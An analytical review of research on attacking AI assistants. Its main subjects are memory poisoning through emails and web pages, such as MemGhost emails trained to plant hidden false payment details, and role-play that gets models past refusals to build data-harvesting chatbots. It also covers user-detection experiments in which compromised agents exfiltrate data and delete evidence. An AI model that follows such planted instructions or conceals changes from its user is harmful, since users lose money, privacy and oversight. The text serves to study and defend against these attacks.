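Memory poisoning differs from poisoning a knowledge base, which is a collection of documents, such as manuals and price lists, that many companies let an assistant search. An attacker who gets a false document into the knowledge base can mislead every employee who asks about that subject, while a false memory usually affects one user. A company can protect its knowledge base by controlling who adds documents, but false memories can arrive by email, and a mailbox has to accept messages from strangers.

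The other problem is leakage between tasks, which can happen without an attacker and involves true information. If the manager mentions an illness while rearranging some meetings, the agent might bring it up weeks later in a letter to a supplier. The effects can be too subtle to notice. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), researchers asked models to build personal websites for invented users, stating each user's age and gender in the request. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 165 lines of code for younger users and 138 for older ones. An assistant's memory can supply the same details without the user mentioning them. The researchers then had 20 people build websites with ChatGPT. Thirteen noticed that it had personalised the text, but nobody mentioned personalisation in the design or the code.

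### Demonstrations and real attempts

Attackers now need less access to poison an assistant's memory than they once did. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes several early attacks. AgentPoison, from 2024, showed how much damage a false entry could do, but assumed that the attacker could already alter the stored data. MINJA, from 2025, required only a series of exchanges with the agent. Newer attacks work through a web page, document or email that the agent reads during a task.

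Pulipaka and colleagues tested this kind of attack on six models, using 700 pairs of documents and false memories. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs, and GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent. Memories meant to change what an agent does were harder to plant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5 per cent of them. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* reports that another attack, GhostWriter, planted about 98 per cent of its false memories and later activated them about 60 per cent of the time.

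The planted entries mostly affected related requests. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a second model chose which entries to retrieve. It picked the false one at least 90 per cent of the time when the request was on the same topic, but at most 18 per cent when it was not. For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, and in 3 to 66 per cent of agent tasks. This narrow effect is enough for an attacker who plants a false account number for a supplier, since it only has to affect payments to that supplier.

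The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, the results show that the weakness exists in real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) presented MemGhost, a tool that writes a single email to plant a false memory in an AI agent without the user noticing. The researchers trained a language model to write these emails by testing drafts on an imitation agent. A draft scored zero if the agent saved nothing. Otherwise, it scored higher if the saved entry was more convincing and the agent's reply revealed less. The trained model then wrote one email for each of 56 new cases, with no feedback from the target. One of the study's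 false memories was that the user's daily limit on Zelle, a payment service, had risen to $10,000.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the entry, kept it hidden and behaved differently in a later session. The researchers tested agents in the background, where they check mail on a schedule, and in the foreground, where they check it when a user asks. They also tested agents with a cautious user, who told the agent to report what it had checked and done. OpenClaw and Hermes are personal agents, and the Claude Code SDK is Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

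| Agent and model | Success in background | Success in foreground | Success when user asks for a report | Entry saved when user asks for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

Asking the agent for a report was very effective at exposing the attack, particularly with GPT-5.4. But the agents often saved the false entry anyway, so the user would still have to delete it, and when an agent works in the background, no user is there to ask for a report. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, usually exposed the attack without being asked because it printed its reasoning in the chat. Developers treat this as a fault, and removing the printed reasoning makes an agent more pleasant to use but tampering harder to see.

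These success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory changed an agent's behaviour when inserted directly, which removed many that would have failed at the last stage. The tests also bypassed spam filters. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the team later sent its emails through ordinary Gmail accounts, and that more than half of the cases still ended with a saved entry. OpenClaw objected that the study had ignored its security guidance, which tells users to have a separate agent with no memory read untrusted mail and pass on a summary. That would probably stop many attacks, although a summary could still include the false bank details.

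Some companies already try to poison assistants' memories for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation. The companies typically put these prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

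Microsoft did not measure how often assistants saved these recommendations, and some of the techniques no longer work on its Copilot assistant. The finding is therefore good evidence that companies are trying this method, but not that it has changed what anyone buys. The method is hard to defend against because the assistant receives the company's words as if the user had typed them. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages and emails may not protect against it.

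### Chatbots that draw people out

An attacker who wants private information can also ask for it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four strategies:

- an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to collect anything
- a direct one that asked for personal details at every turn
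- a user-benefit one that answered the person's question first and then asked
- a reciprocal one that also offered sympathy, told stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality

Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most details, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer, but significantly more than the ordinary one. Over 90 per cent of people who talked to the three malicious chatbots disclosed something personal, and over 80 per cent responded to every request. When the researchers instead offered people a form before the conversation, only 24 per cent disclosed anything and 6 per cent answered everything. The comparison slightly favours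 the chatbots, because people filling in the form had not yet received any help. People most commonly disclosed fairly ordinary details, such as age, hobbies and country, but some also revealed health conditions or income.

People rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots as riskier and thought they asked for too much. One participant said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Participants also lied to these chatbots more. The researchers checked some of the conversations against participants' records on the recruitment site and confirmed 40 cases of false information, 33 involving the direct and user-benefit chatbots and four involving the reciprocal one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one. Counting disclosures therefore overstates how well the direct and user-benefit strategies work, and a sensible attacker would probably choose the reciprocal strategy,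 which relies on sympathy.

Building these chatbots took little skill. The models refused when Zhan and colleagues simply told them to collect personal information, but complied when told to play a detective or investigator. The largest model collected the most information. Its users noticed that it asked for a lot, but did not consider it riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller ones. Each paid participant had only one short conversation, and an assistant that someone confides in daily for months could collect far more.

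Conversations with a chatbot that isn't malicious can also reach more people and companies than the user expects. In mid-2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines find it. Thousands of conversations, some of them very personal, appeared in Google's results without anyone breaking in. Many users had apparently not understood what the box did, and OpenAI withdrew the option. Other data is sent without any such choice by the user. Vekaria and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, recorded the network traffic of popular AI browser assistants and found that some sent users' prompts and identifiers to outside trackers such as Google Analytics.

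### Controls over memory

The major assistants let users turn memory off, delete individual entries, or start a temporary conversation that adds nothing to memory. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, identify a weakness in each. Turning memory off loses the useful entries along with the unwanted ones. Users have to find an entry before they can delete it. They also have to choose a temporary conversation at the start, when they may not know what they will reveal.

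The researchers surveyed 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Some could not find the entry in a long list. Others deleted it but doubted that it was gone, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. Telling them to share less would not have helped much, since many had needed advice about their health, relationships or legal problems. The survey recruited only people who had regretted a disclosure, so it does not show how common these difficulties are.

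There is also little evidence on how often people open their memory settings. Zhang and colleagues assume that users rarely check, but they did not measure it. The assumption is plausible for OpenClaw, whose memory files keep growing. Users also differ in how they want to control memory. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a small interview study with users of AI companions, one person wanted the AI to ask before using a memory, while another preferred to mark entries as wrong or outdated. Even a diligent user will miss some false entries. The manager would probably spot an invented preference, but not one wrong digit in a supplier's account number.

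Source labels could help with that. A label showing that the account number came from a stranger's email would let the software refuse to use it for payments. Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling sources, logging every change to memory, and asking the user to confirm before the agent saves anything lasting. OpenClaw told The Hacker News that it was considering all three. Labels would not catch the "Summarize with AI" prompts, however, because those arrive under the user's own name. Confirmation would catch them if the user read the request carefully, but an assistant that saves things constantly would have to interrupt the user each time.

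Developers can also instruct the model not to save anything from outside content. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simple instruction of this kind stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro and cut the share of false preferences and beliefs saved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64 to 21 per cent. It made little difference to the other four models, and GPT-5.5 still saved 95 per cent. An automatically refined version of the instruction reduced GPT-5.5's figure to about 1 per cent. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the new instruction, GPT-5.5's figure rose to 15 per cent and Kimi-K2.6's rose from 6 to 65 per cent. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, also found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit.

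Xu and colleagues built a system called FENCE that combines standing rules with expiry. Users choose from 15 categories of information, such as health, finances and emotional troubles, and the software keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. By default, it deletes the conversation after 24 hours. Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory screen on the same task, and found FENCE easier to use and understand, and more trustworthy. The results are encouraging, but they reflect first impressions from a one-hour session with an invented scenario. FENCE also protects private information better than it prevents false memories, since a planted preference for some brand of software fits none of the 15 categories.

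Separate memories for separate tasks would limit both leakage and poisoning. If the agent kept its notes on payments apart from its notes on web research, a false entry from a website could not redirect a payment, and an illness mentioned while planning meetings would stay out of letters to suppliers. Some users would welcome this, since participants in *Biased or Personalized?* liked personalisation that saved them work but disliked it when ChatGPT carried details into unrelated tasks. However, separation would also keep useful knowledge from being shared between tasks. An agent that learns from the mail that a supplier always delivers late could not use this when researching alternatives, unless the manager explained it again.

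How much personalisation users would lose under any of these controls is still mostly guesswork. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the loss but did not measure it. Pulipaka and colleagues checked that their stricter instructions still let models save things when users directly asked them to, but only 4 per cent of the ChatGPT entries that Dash, Wu and colleagues studied came from such requests. A defence could pass that check and still block most of what an assistant would normally learn, and nobody knows how much of that users would miss.

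## Whether people notice that their assistant has been compromised

When an attack gets past the software's defenses, only the user is left to notice it. A compromised mail agent may produce an odd sentence or a price that looks too high, which an attentive person could catch. In experiments, people usually missed such signs, and some who sensed a problem carried on anyway.

### How a compromised assistant differs from phishing

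A phishing message arrives uninvited, and the attacker has to persuade its reader to click, pay or type in a password. With a compromised assistant, the attacker only has to mislead the AI, and the person then gets the result from a helper they chose, in answer to their own request. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this agent-mediated deception in *Are You Sure?* and argue that the person's main question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" A manager who asked for a summary of the morning's mail will check whether it is complete and useful, and has no particular reason to wonder whether an attacker influenced it.

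The usual warning signs are also missing, because the summary comes from the same program as yesterday's and is written in the same style. People can check a suspicious email by phoning the supposed sender, but they may check an assistant's answer only by asking the assistant again. Some attacks don't require the manager to believe anything, because the agent can forward a contract and delete the evidence before the manager reads its summary.

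It is therefore plausible that people notice a compromised assistant less often than they notice phishing. Li and colleagues did not compare the two, since none of their participants faced ordinary phishing.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a platform on which people do realistic tasks with AI agents while the software attacks those agents. They recruited 329 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and kept 303 after removing those who rushed, ignored instructions or gave nonsensical answers. Most had degrees, and 39 per cent worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of the nine scenarios. The researchers told them to concentrate on the tasks and revealed the attacks only afterwards.

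The attacks targeted what an agent perceives, what it remembers or what it does:

| Target | Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Write cover letters | Hidden text made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" |
| Perception | Choose a job candidate | Invisible text in a CV inflated one candidate's qualifications |
| Perception | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a questionnaire raised the patient's depression score |
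| Perception | Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code misled the agent |
| Perception | Answer a question from the web | A web page made the agent turn off its search tool and invent citations |
| Memory | Suggest a software library | A planted guide led the agent to recommend a malicious package |
| Memory | Book a health appointment and a flight | The agent mentioned heart surgery in the flight booking |
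| Memory | Handle email | The agent sent personal data to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Action | Compare ways to travel | A tool's description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare |

The flight booking involved a leak between tasks, with no outside attacker. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked 98.9 per cent of the time in trial runs, so nearly everyone had a successful attack to notice.

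Each participant got one of three warnings. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and a warning beside every answer. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, and had to acknowledge it to continue. The researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each task, and invited those who answered "yes" or "unsure" to describe it.

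The rate of noticing the compromise was 8.6 per cent with the disclaimer, 20.0 per cent with the constant reminder and 25.0 per cent with the interrupting alert. Only 24 per cent noticed the disclaimer itself. Fewer people could correctly describe what had happened, with rates of 2.7 per cent for the disclaimer and 17.2 per cent for the alert. Yet before the tasks, 75.3 per cent of participants had felt confident that they could spot problems in an AI's output, and a similar share had said that they often checked it.

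### Problems with the HAT-Lab figures

Li and colleagues say that they randomly assigned participants to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people. Beside the three rates, however, they print group sizes of 183, 60 and 60, and they do not explain the difference. The printed sizes fit the results if the percentages refer to tasks:

| Warning | Group size in the text | Group size beside the rate | Noticed | Tasks implied |
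|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 101 | 183 | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Constant reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

The figure of 8.6 per cent matches 47 tasks out of 549, but no whole number of people out of 183. The study's overall rate of 14.1 per cent also matches these sizes, whereas three roughly equal groups would give about 18 per cent.

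The paper's claim that only 8.6 per cent of participants perceived the attacks is wrong. It reports elsewhere that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed something at least once, which is still low. The group sizes also cast doubt on the comparison between warnings, because random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the groups were filled at different times or in different ways, the people in them may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

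Counting "unsure" as noticing raised the rates. The questionnaires probably raised them too, because each one described the attack right after asking whether the person had noticed anything, so by the second questionnaire participants had good reason to search their memories for something odd. On the other hand, participants had no money or reputation of their own at stake, and the manager might look harder at a payment from the firm's account.

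More seriously, every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. A participant who answered "unsure" every time would have scored perfectly. The stronger warnings may have helped people tell bad output from good, or may only have made them more willing to say that something seemed wrong. The rise in correct descriptions suggests that at least part of the improvement was real, though the alert also pointed people towards the suspicious output.

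A low detection rate also does not prove that people were careless. Anyone who reads a cover letter closely can find "Universität" in it, but a traveller would have to look up the competitor's fare elsewhere to learn that the agent's comparison listed it $10 too high, and then the agent would have saved them little work.

### Why people missed the attacks

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six "cognitive failure modes":

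- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security.
- Partial verification: they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- Utility override: the agent is so useful that they accept risks they know about.
- Transparency preference: they take a security warning as the mark of a well-made system, and trust it more.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
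- Vigilance degradation: after good experiences, they check less.

The researchers also propose that these patterns develop in order, with people first finding the assistant useful, then checking it less, and finally surrendering their judgement completely. The quotations are good evidence that people think in these ways, but they can't establish how common each pattern is. A 40-minute session is also too short to show one pattern developing into the next over months of use.

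Transparency preference has some further support, and it is the most worrying of the six for anyone designing a warning. People who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attacks often reported more trust in AI afterwards. They also enjoyed the experience most. In the alert group, they rated its pleasantness 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed an attack.

Li and colleagues also describe a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the falsified medical report as the most severe attack, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. However, they gave this rating after the questionnaire had described the attack. The ratings show that people recognise a danger once somebody explains it, but are weak evidence of what they knew while doing the task.

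It is hard to predict who will notice an attack. People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations reported noticing one in 24.3 per cent of tasks, against 6.9 per cent for everyone else. But they answered both questions after the task, and people who have spotted something odd will naturally call the output inconsistent. The 85 people who noticed something had started with slightly less trust in AI than the others (3.68 out of 5 against 3.96), but a separate analysis by task found almost no difference between people with high and low initial trust. Confidence made no difference. Past bad experience with AI was a more consistent predictor, with rates of 9.5 per cent for people who had or might have had such an experience and 5.0 per cent for those who had not.

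### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than other people because they judge the quality of the agent's work but trust the process that produced it. With the disclaimer, professionals noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks and others noticed 9.6 per cent.

These percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342. The researchers report no statistical test of the difference, but a simple one gives a *p*-value of about 0.24, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the two groups were equally good. The professionals also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but pooling the results for all three gives 44 of 357 tasks against 84 of 552, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test treats a person's three tasks as independent, which probably makes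 the evidence look stronger than it is.

The study has a firmer result about education. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed attacks in 4.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 10.7 per cent for people with less education, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But an advanced degree may be in a field unrelated to code, so this result only weakly supports a theory about specialist knowledge.

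Other research offers little support for the paradox. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When they saw only the AI's label, the tutors made the wrong decision on 66 per cent of the questions where the AI was wrong, and the public on 75.5 per cent. The tutors' small advantage was not significant when the AI gave written reasons. A review of older research on automation, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both novices and experts check machines too little.

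Professionals can miss problems even when nobody has tampered with the assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Although they knew that the researchers would evaluate security, none produced a fully secure program, and many did not realise that theirs was insecure. People can therefore miss an attacker's changes among the assistant's ordinary mistakes. This suggests that expertise does not reliably protect people from a compromised assistant, but nobody has shown that it makes them more vulnerable.

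### Which warnings might help

Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify, but the evidence for interruption is limited. Both stronger warnings did far better than the disclaimer, but the alert beat the constant reminder by only 45 tasks to 36 out of 180, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence that easy verification helps comes from comparing scenarios. When the alert replaced the disclaimer, the share of people who noticed rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for web search, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for travel and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email. The researchers think this is because a person can check a letter at a glance, while checking an itinerary or the origin of an email takes real work. This is plausible, but they did not measure how long the checks took, and the numbers are small.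 If the 60 people with the alert were split evenly, 20 did each scenario, so eight and ten people noticed in the two easy scenarios and three in each of the hard ones.

The source labels proposed for memory could also make the mail agent's payments quick to check, if a payment showed that its account number had changed yesterday and linked to the email that supplied the new number. The manager could then telephone the supplier about that one payment. An alert that read only "this output may be unsafe" would leave the manager to work out what to check, and most people would probably dismiss it.

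The alert also depends on software that can recognise suspicious output. In HAT-Lab, the researchers had planted the attacks themselves, but a real detector would miss some attacks and interrupt a lot of harmless work, which could cause approval fatigue.

### Following advice without trusting it

HAT-Lab recorded whether people said they had noticed an attack, but noticing is useful only if it changes what they do. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) studied how people acted on bad advice from a chatbot. They asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with the help of a company chatbot. Participants believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was. Their five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and the screen lock. They worked on a real Windows system, so the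 researchers could see which settings they changed.

The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons. It recommended passwords of three or four characters, for example, because "modern practices no longer require long passwords". It also told people to open two risky firewall ports, run several antivirus programs at once, leave the drive unencrypted and turn off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so each topic came with good advice for some people and bad advice for others.

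Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice they got, four followed some of it, and three followed none. With two tasks per person, that means people followed bad advice in 20 of the 30 tasks, but Lit and colleagues count only 16 as completed the wrong way. They may have left out people who followed the advice but did not think they had finished. Both counts are more than half of the tasks.

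Participants noticed the change. They reported trusting the sound chatbot in 34 tasks and distrusting it in eight, compared with 11 and 17 for the compromised one. But several of those who distrusted it followed its advice anyway, some because they didn't know enough to do otherwise. One wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions", and had little confidence in the result. People resisted bad advice best when common sense was enough to judge it. Most could see why an unattended laptop should lock its screen, and only one person fully trusted the advice to turn the lock off. The antivirus advice fooled more people because having two lines of defence sounds safer than having one.

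People also seemed to trust the chatbot too much on what a setting should be because it was usually right about where to find it. One participant thought the chatbot was wrong to tell them to disable the screen lock, but still raised their trust rating from two to three, apparently because its directions to the settings page were correct. An attacker could exploit this by making a compromised assistant as helpful as possible except in the advice meant to cause harm.

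None of the 15 reported suspecting that anyone had tampered with the chatbot. They attributed its advice to confusion or poor quality. Some interviewees in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reacted similarly to manipulative chatbots. One said that an unprompted personal question had "crossed a line" but did not consider it manipulation, and some who knew little about AI doubted their own judgement instead. A manager who thinks the agent merely made a mistake will correct the mistake and keep using the agent, which leaves a poisoned memory in place.

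The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people obey a chatbot. Participants knew that researchers were watching, could not look anything up online, and had instructions to act on the chatbot's advice. The uncompromised chatbot also made mistakes, including suggestions of very long screen-lock delays, so the two chatbots differed less clearly than intended. Still, new employees often have to follow a company system they do not fully trust. Lit and colleagues suggest, without having tested either idea, that chatbots should display advice separately from step-by-step directions and cite company documents that employees can check.

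### Watching an agent work

People may do better if they can watch the agent's steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this using websites with dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. The manipulation was aimed at the agent and its user, but nobody had hijacked the agent itself, so the study bears more on supervision in general than on compromise.

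Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings of its work beside a written account of its plan, and could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest to show disagreement. Tang and colleagues report that people avoided manipulation more often when supervising in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their table, however, shows better results in ten tasks, worse results in two and no change in four, where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which 33 per cent of people handled correctly alone and 80 per cent when supervising. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the results for single tasks are rough.

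The improvement came mostly from caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something they did not expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could protect themselves this way without knowing what was wrong, which is encouraging, since so few people in HAT-Lab could identify an attack. But stopping also leaves the task unfinished. All 16 websites contained a manipulation, so this study did not measure how often people stop when nothing is wrong either.

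Supervision also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was looking at. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, people said no in 66 per cent of supervised tasks and 59 per cent of the tasks they did alone. The gap is small, and Tang and colleagues report no significance test, but the interviews also suggest that people noticed less when supervising. Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between the plan and the video and often missing actions as they switched. An attack that made the mail agent leave something out, such as an important message, would affect a part of the screen that nobody was watching.

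### What exposure to attacks teaches

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people learn by experiencing harmless attacks. Among participants who had noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert, over 90 per cent said they would be more cautious in future. They stated this intention minutes after the researchers had revealed the attacks, and nobody checked whether they behaved differently in another task or a month later.

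Older research on automation did measure behaviour. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm and diagnosed the problem when a fault occurred. The students were all told that the aid might fail, but only half experienced failures in training, when it missed two faults out of ten. In the test afterwards, the aid raised nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures.

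By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost vanished, at 22 per cent against 18. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Exposure in training also did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis from the aid, which 74 per cent of them followed, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms, so people seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed them.

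Training in ordinary workplaces has been less effective. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large health organisation. Over eight months the organisation sent them ten simulated phishing messages. Clicking took employees straight to a training page, or only to an error message if they were in the control group. Training lowered the average failure rate by 2 per cent. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later message, but they may already have been more careful.

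The students had hours of practice and feedback on each fault they missed, while most of the employees closed a web page. That may explain much of the difference, and it suggests that people would need to spend substantial time and attention on a simulator. The simulator would also need to cover many kinds of failure. A manager who has caught a forged account number in training will probably check account numbers more carefully, but may still accept a summary that leaves out a message.

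## How attackers exploit or damage trust in AI advice

Attackers can exploit people's trust in AI to get them to accept wrong advice, or their distrust to get them to ignore correct advice. For example, a manager who sees the mail agent make one bad mistake may start ignoring its warnings, even when it correctly flags an invoice as forged.

### Appropriate reliance

Psychologists developed the vocabulary for these problems while studying autopilots, alarms and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, and noted that false alarms often cause disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. People can rely on a system without trusting it, as when they followed a chatbot's security advice although they distrusted it.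 Lee and See wanted designers to aim for trust that matches what a system can do.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that a person agrees with, and under-reliance as the share of its right decisions that the person departs from. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace the search for evidence, as when the manager pays an invoice because the agent raised no objection. People can also over-rely without this bias, such as when they check carefully but lack the knowledge to spot the error.

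### Why more trust is not the goal

A simple model shows how reliance affects results. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. The person accepts its advice with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. After rejecting the advice, the person decides alone and is right with probability *h*. The accuracy of the team is then

*p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

The part before the plus sign in the middle covers cases in which the AI is right, so the person can succeed by accepting its advice or by reaching the right answer alone. The rest covers cases in which the AI is wrong, and the person has to reject its advice and then find the right answer. With *h* = 0.7, the model gives these results:

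| Situation | *p* | *a* | *b* | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 88.7% |
| An attack makes the AI less accurate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 63.8% |
| An attack makes the person distrust a sound AI | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 78.0% |
| The person accepts everything | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90.0% |
| The person accepts only right advice | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 97.0% |

When the attack lowers the AI's accuracy and the person keeps relying on it as much as before, the team's accuracy falls below the 70 per cent that the person would achieve alone. Distrust does less harm in this example, but the team still loses more than ten percentage points of accuracy that the AI could have provided.

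In normal work, this person would do slightly better by accepting all the AI's advice. But under the attack on the AI, the accuracy of someone who accepted everything would fall to 60 per cent, while someone who accepted only right advice would still reach 88 per cent. If a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, *a* and *b* both equal *t* and the formula reduces to *tp* + (1 − *t*)*h*, so raising *t* helps only while the AI is more accurate than the person. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice more often (raising *a*) and wrong advice less often (lowering *b*).

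The model may also explain why people become less vigilant. Lowering *b* by 0.1 adds only 0.7 points to the team's accuracy in normal work, compared with 2.8 points during the attack. Checking therefore seems like wasted effort until an attack occurs.

Several of the model's assumptions are generous. It assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, although cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. It also assumes that rejected advice has no influence and that *a* and *b* stay fixed, although people would adjust. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is automatically right, so the formula would need changing. The model's most serious limitation for security is that it counts all decisions equally. One forged invoice in a thousand hardly affects *p*, but it could cost the firm more than all its other mistakes combined.

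### Making people distrust a sound AI

An attacker can lower *a* by making the AI err where people are sure to notice. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 225 online workers who identified birds in photographs with help from an AI that was 96 per cent accurate. In each task, people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 tasks by adding noise to the photograph, which changed the AI's answer. They picked the five tasks at random for some people, and for others chose tasks in which a separate model predicted that people would feel confident.

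They left the last ten tasks alone, and the AI got all of them right. In these tasks, people who had seen it fail on birds they felt sure about relied on it less than people who had seen it fail at random (*p* = 0.031), so they also made more mistakes. The difference in reported trust was weaker (*p* = 0.07), and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it.

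Timing had a small effect, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. Every participant experienced attacks, so the experiment shows that timing matters but not how much the attacks reduced reliance in total. The attack is still hard to defend against, because people can correct every error they see and end up worse off. Someone planning to send the firm a forged invoice could first send harmless messages that set off absurd fraud warnings, so that the manager dismisses the warning about the invoice.

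Lu and colleagues then wrote software that decides when to attack. It estimates a person's hidden level of trust from which recommendations they accept, and looks two tasks ahead. In the tests, the attacker's payoff was

*U* = 0.5*N*(rejections) − *cN*(attacks)

where *N* counts each kind of event and *c* is the cost of an attack, such as the risk of exposure. When attacks were moderately expensive, the software earned more than attacking always, never, at random or only when people were confident. But it faced only simulated people. The researchers suggest that defenders protect the AI most carefully on cases that people find easy, which designers might otherwise neglect because people can handle those cases themselves.

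### Keeping trust alive between attacks

An attacker who wants people to accept wrong advice depends on their trust in the AI, and every visible error may reduce that trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) examined this in *Position* with a model in which good results raise a person's reliance on the AI and bad results lower it. The person uses the AI only while their reliance stays above a threshold.

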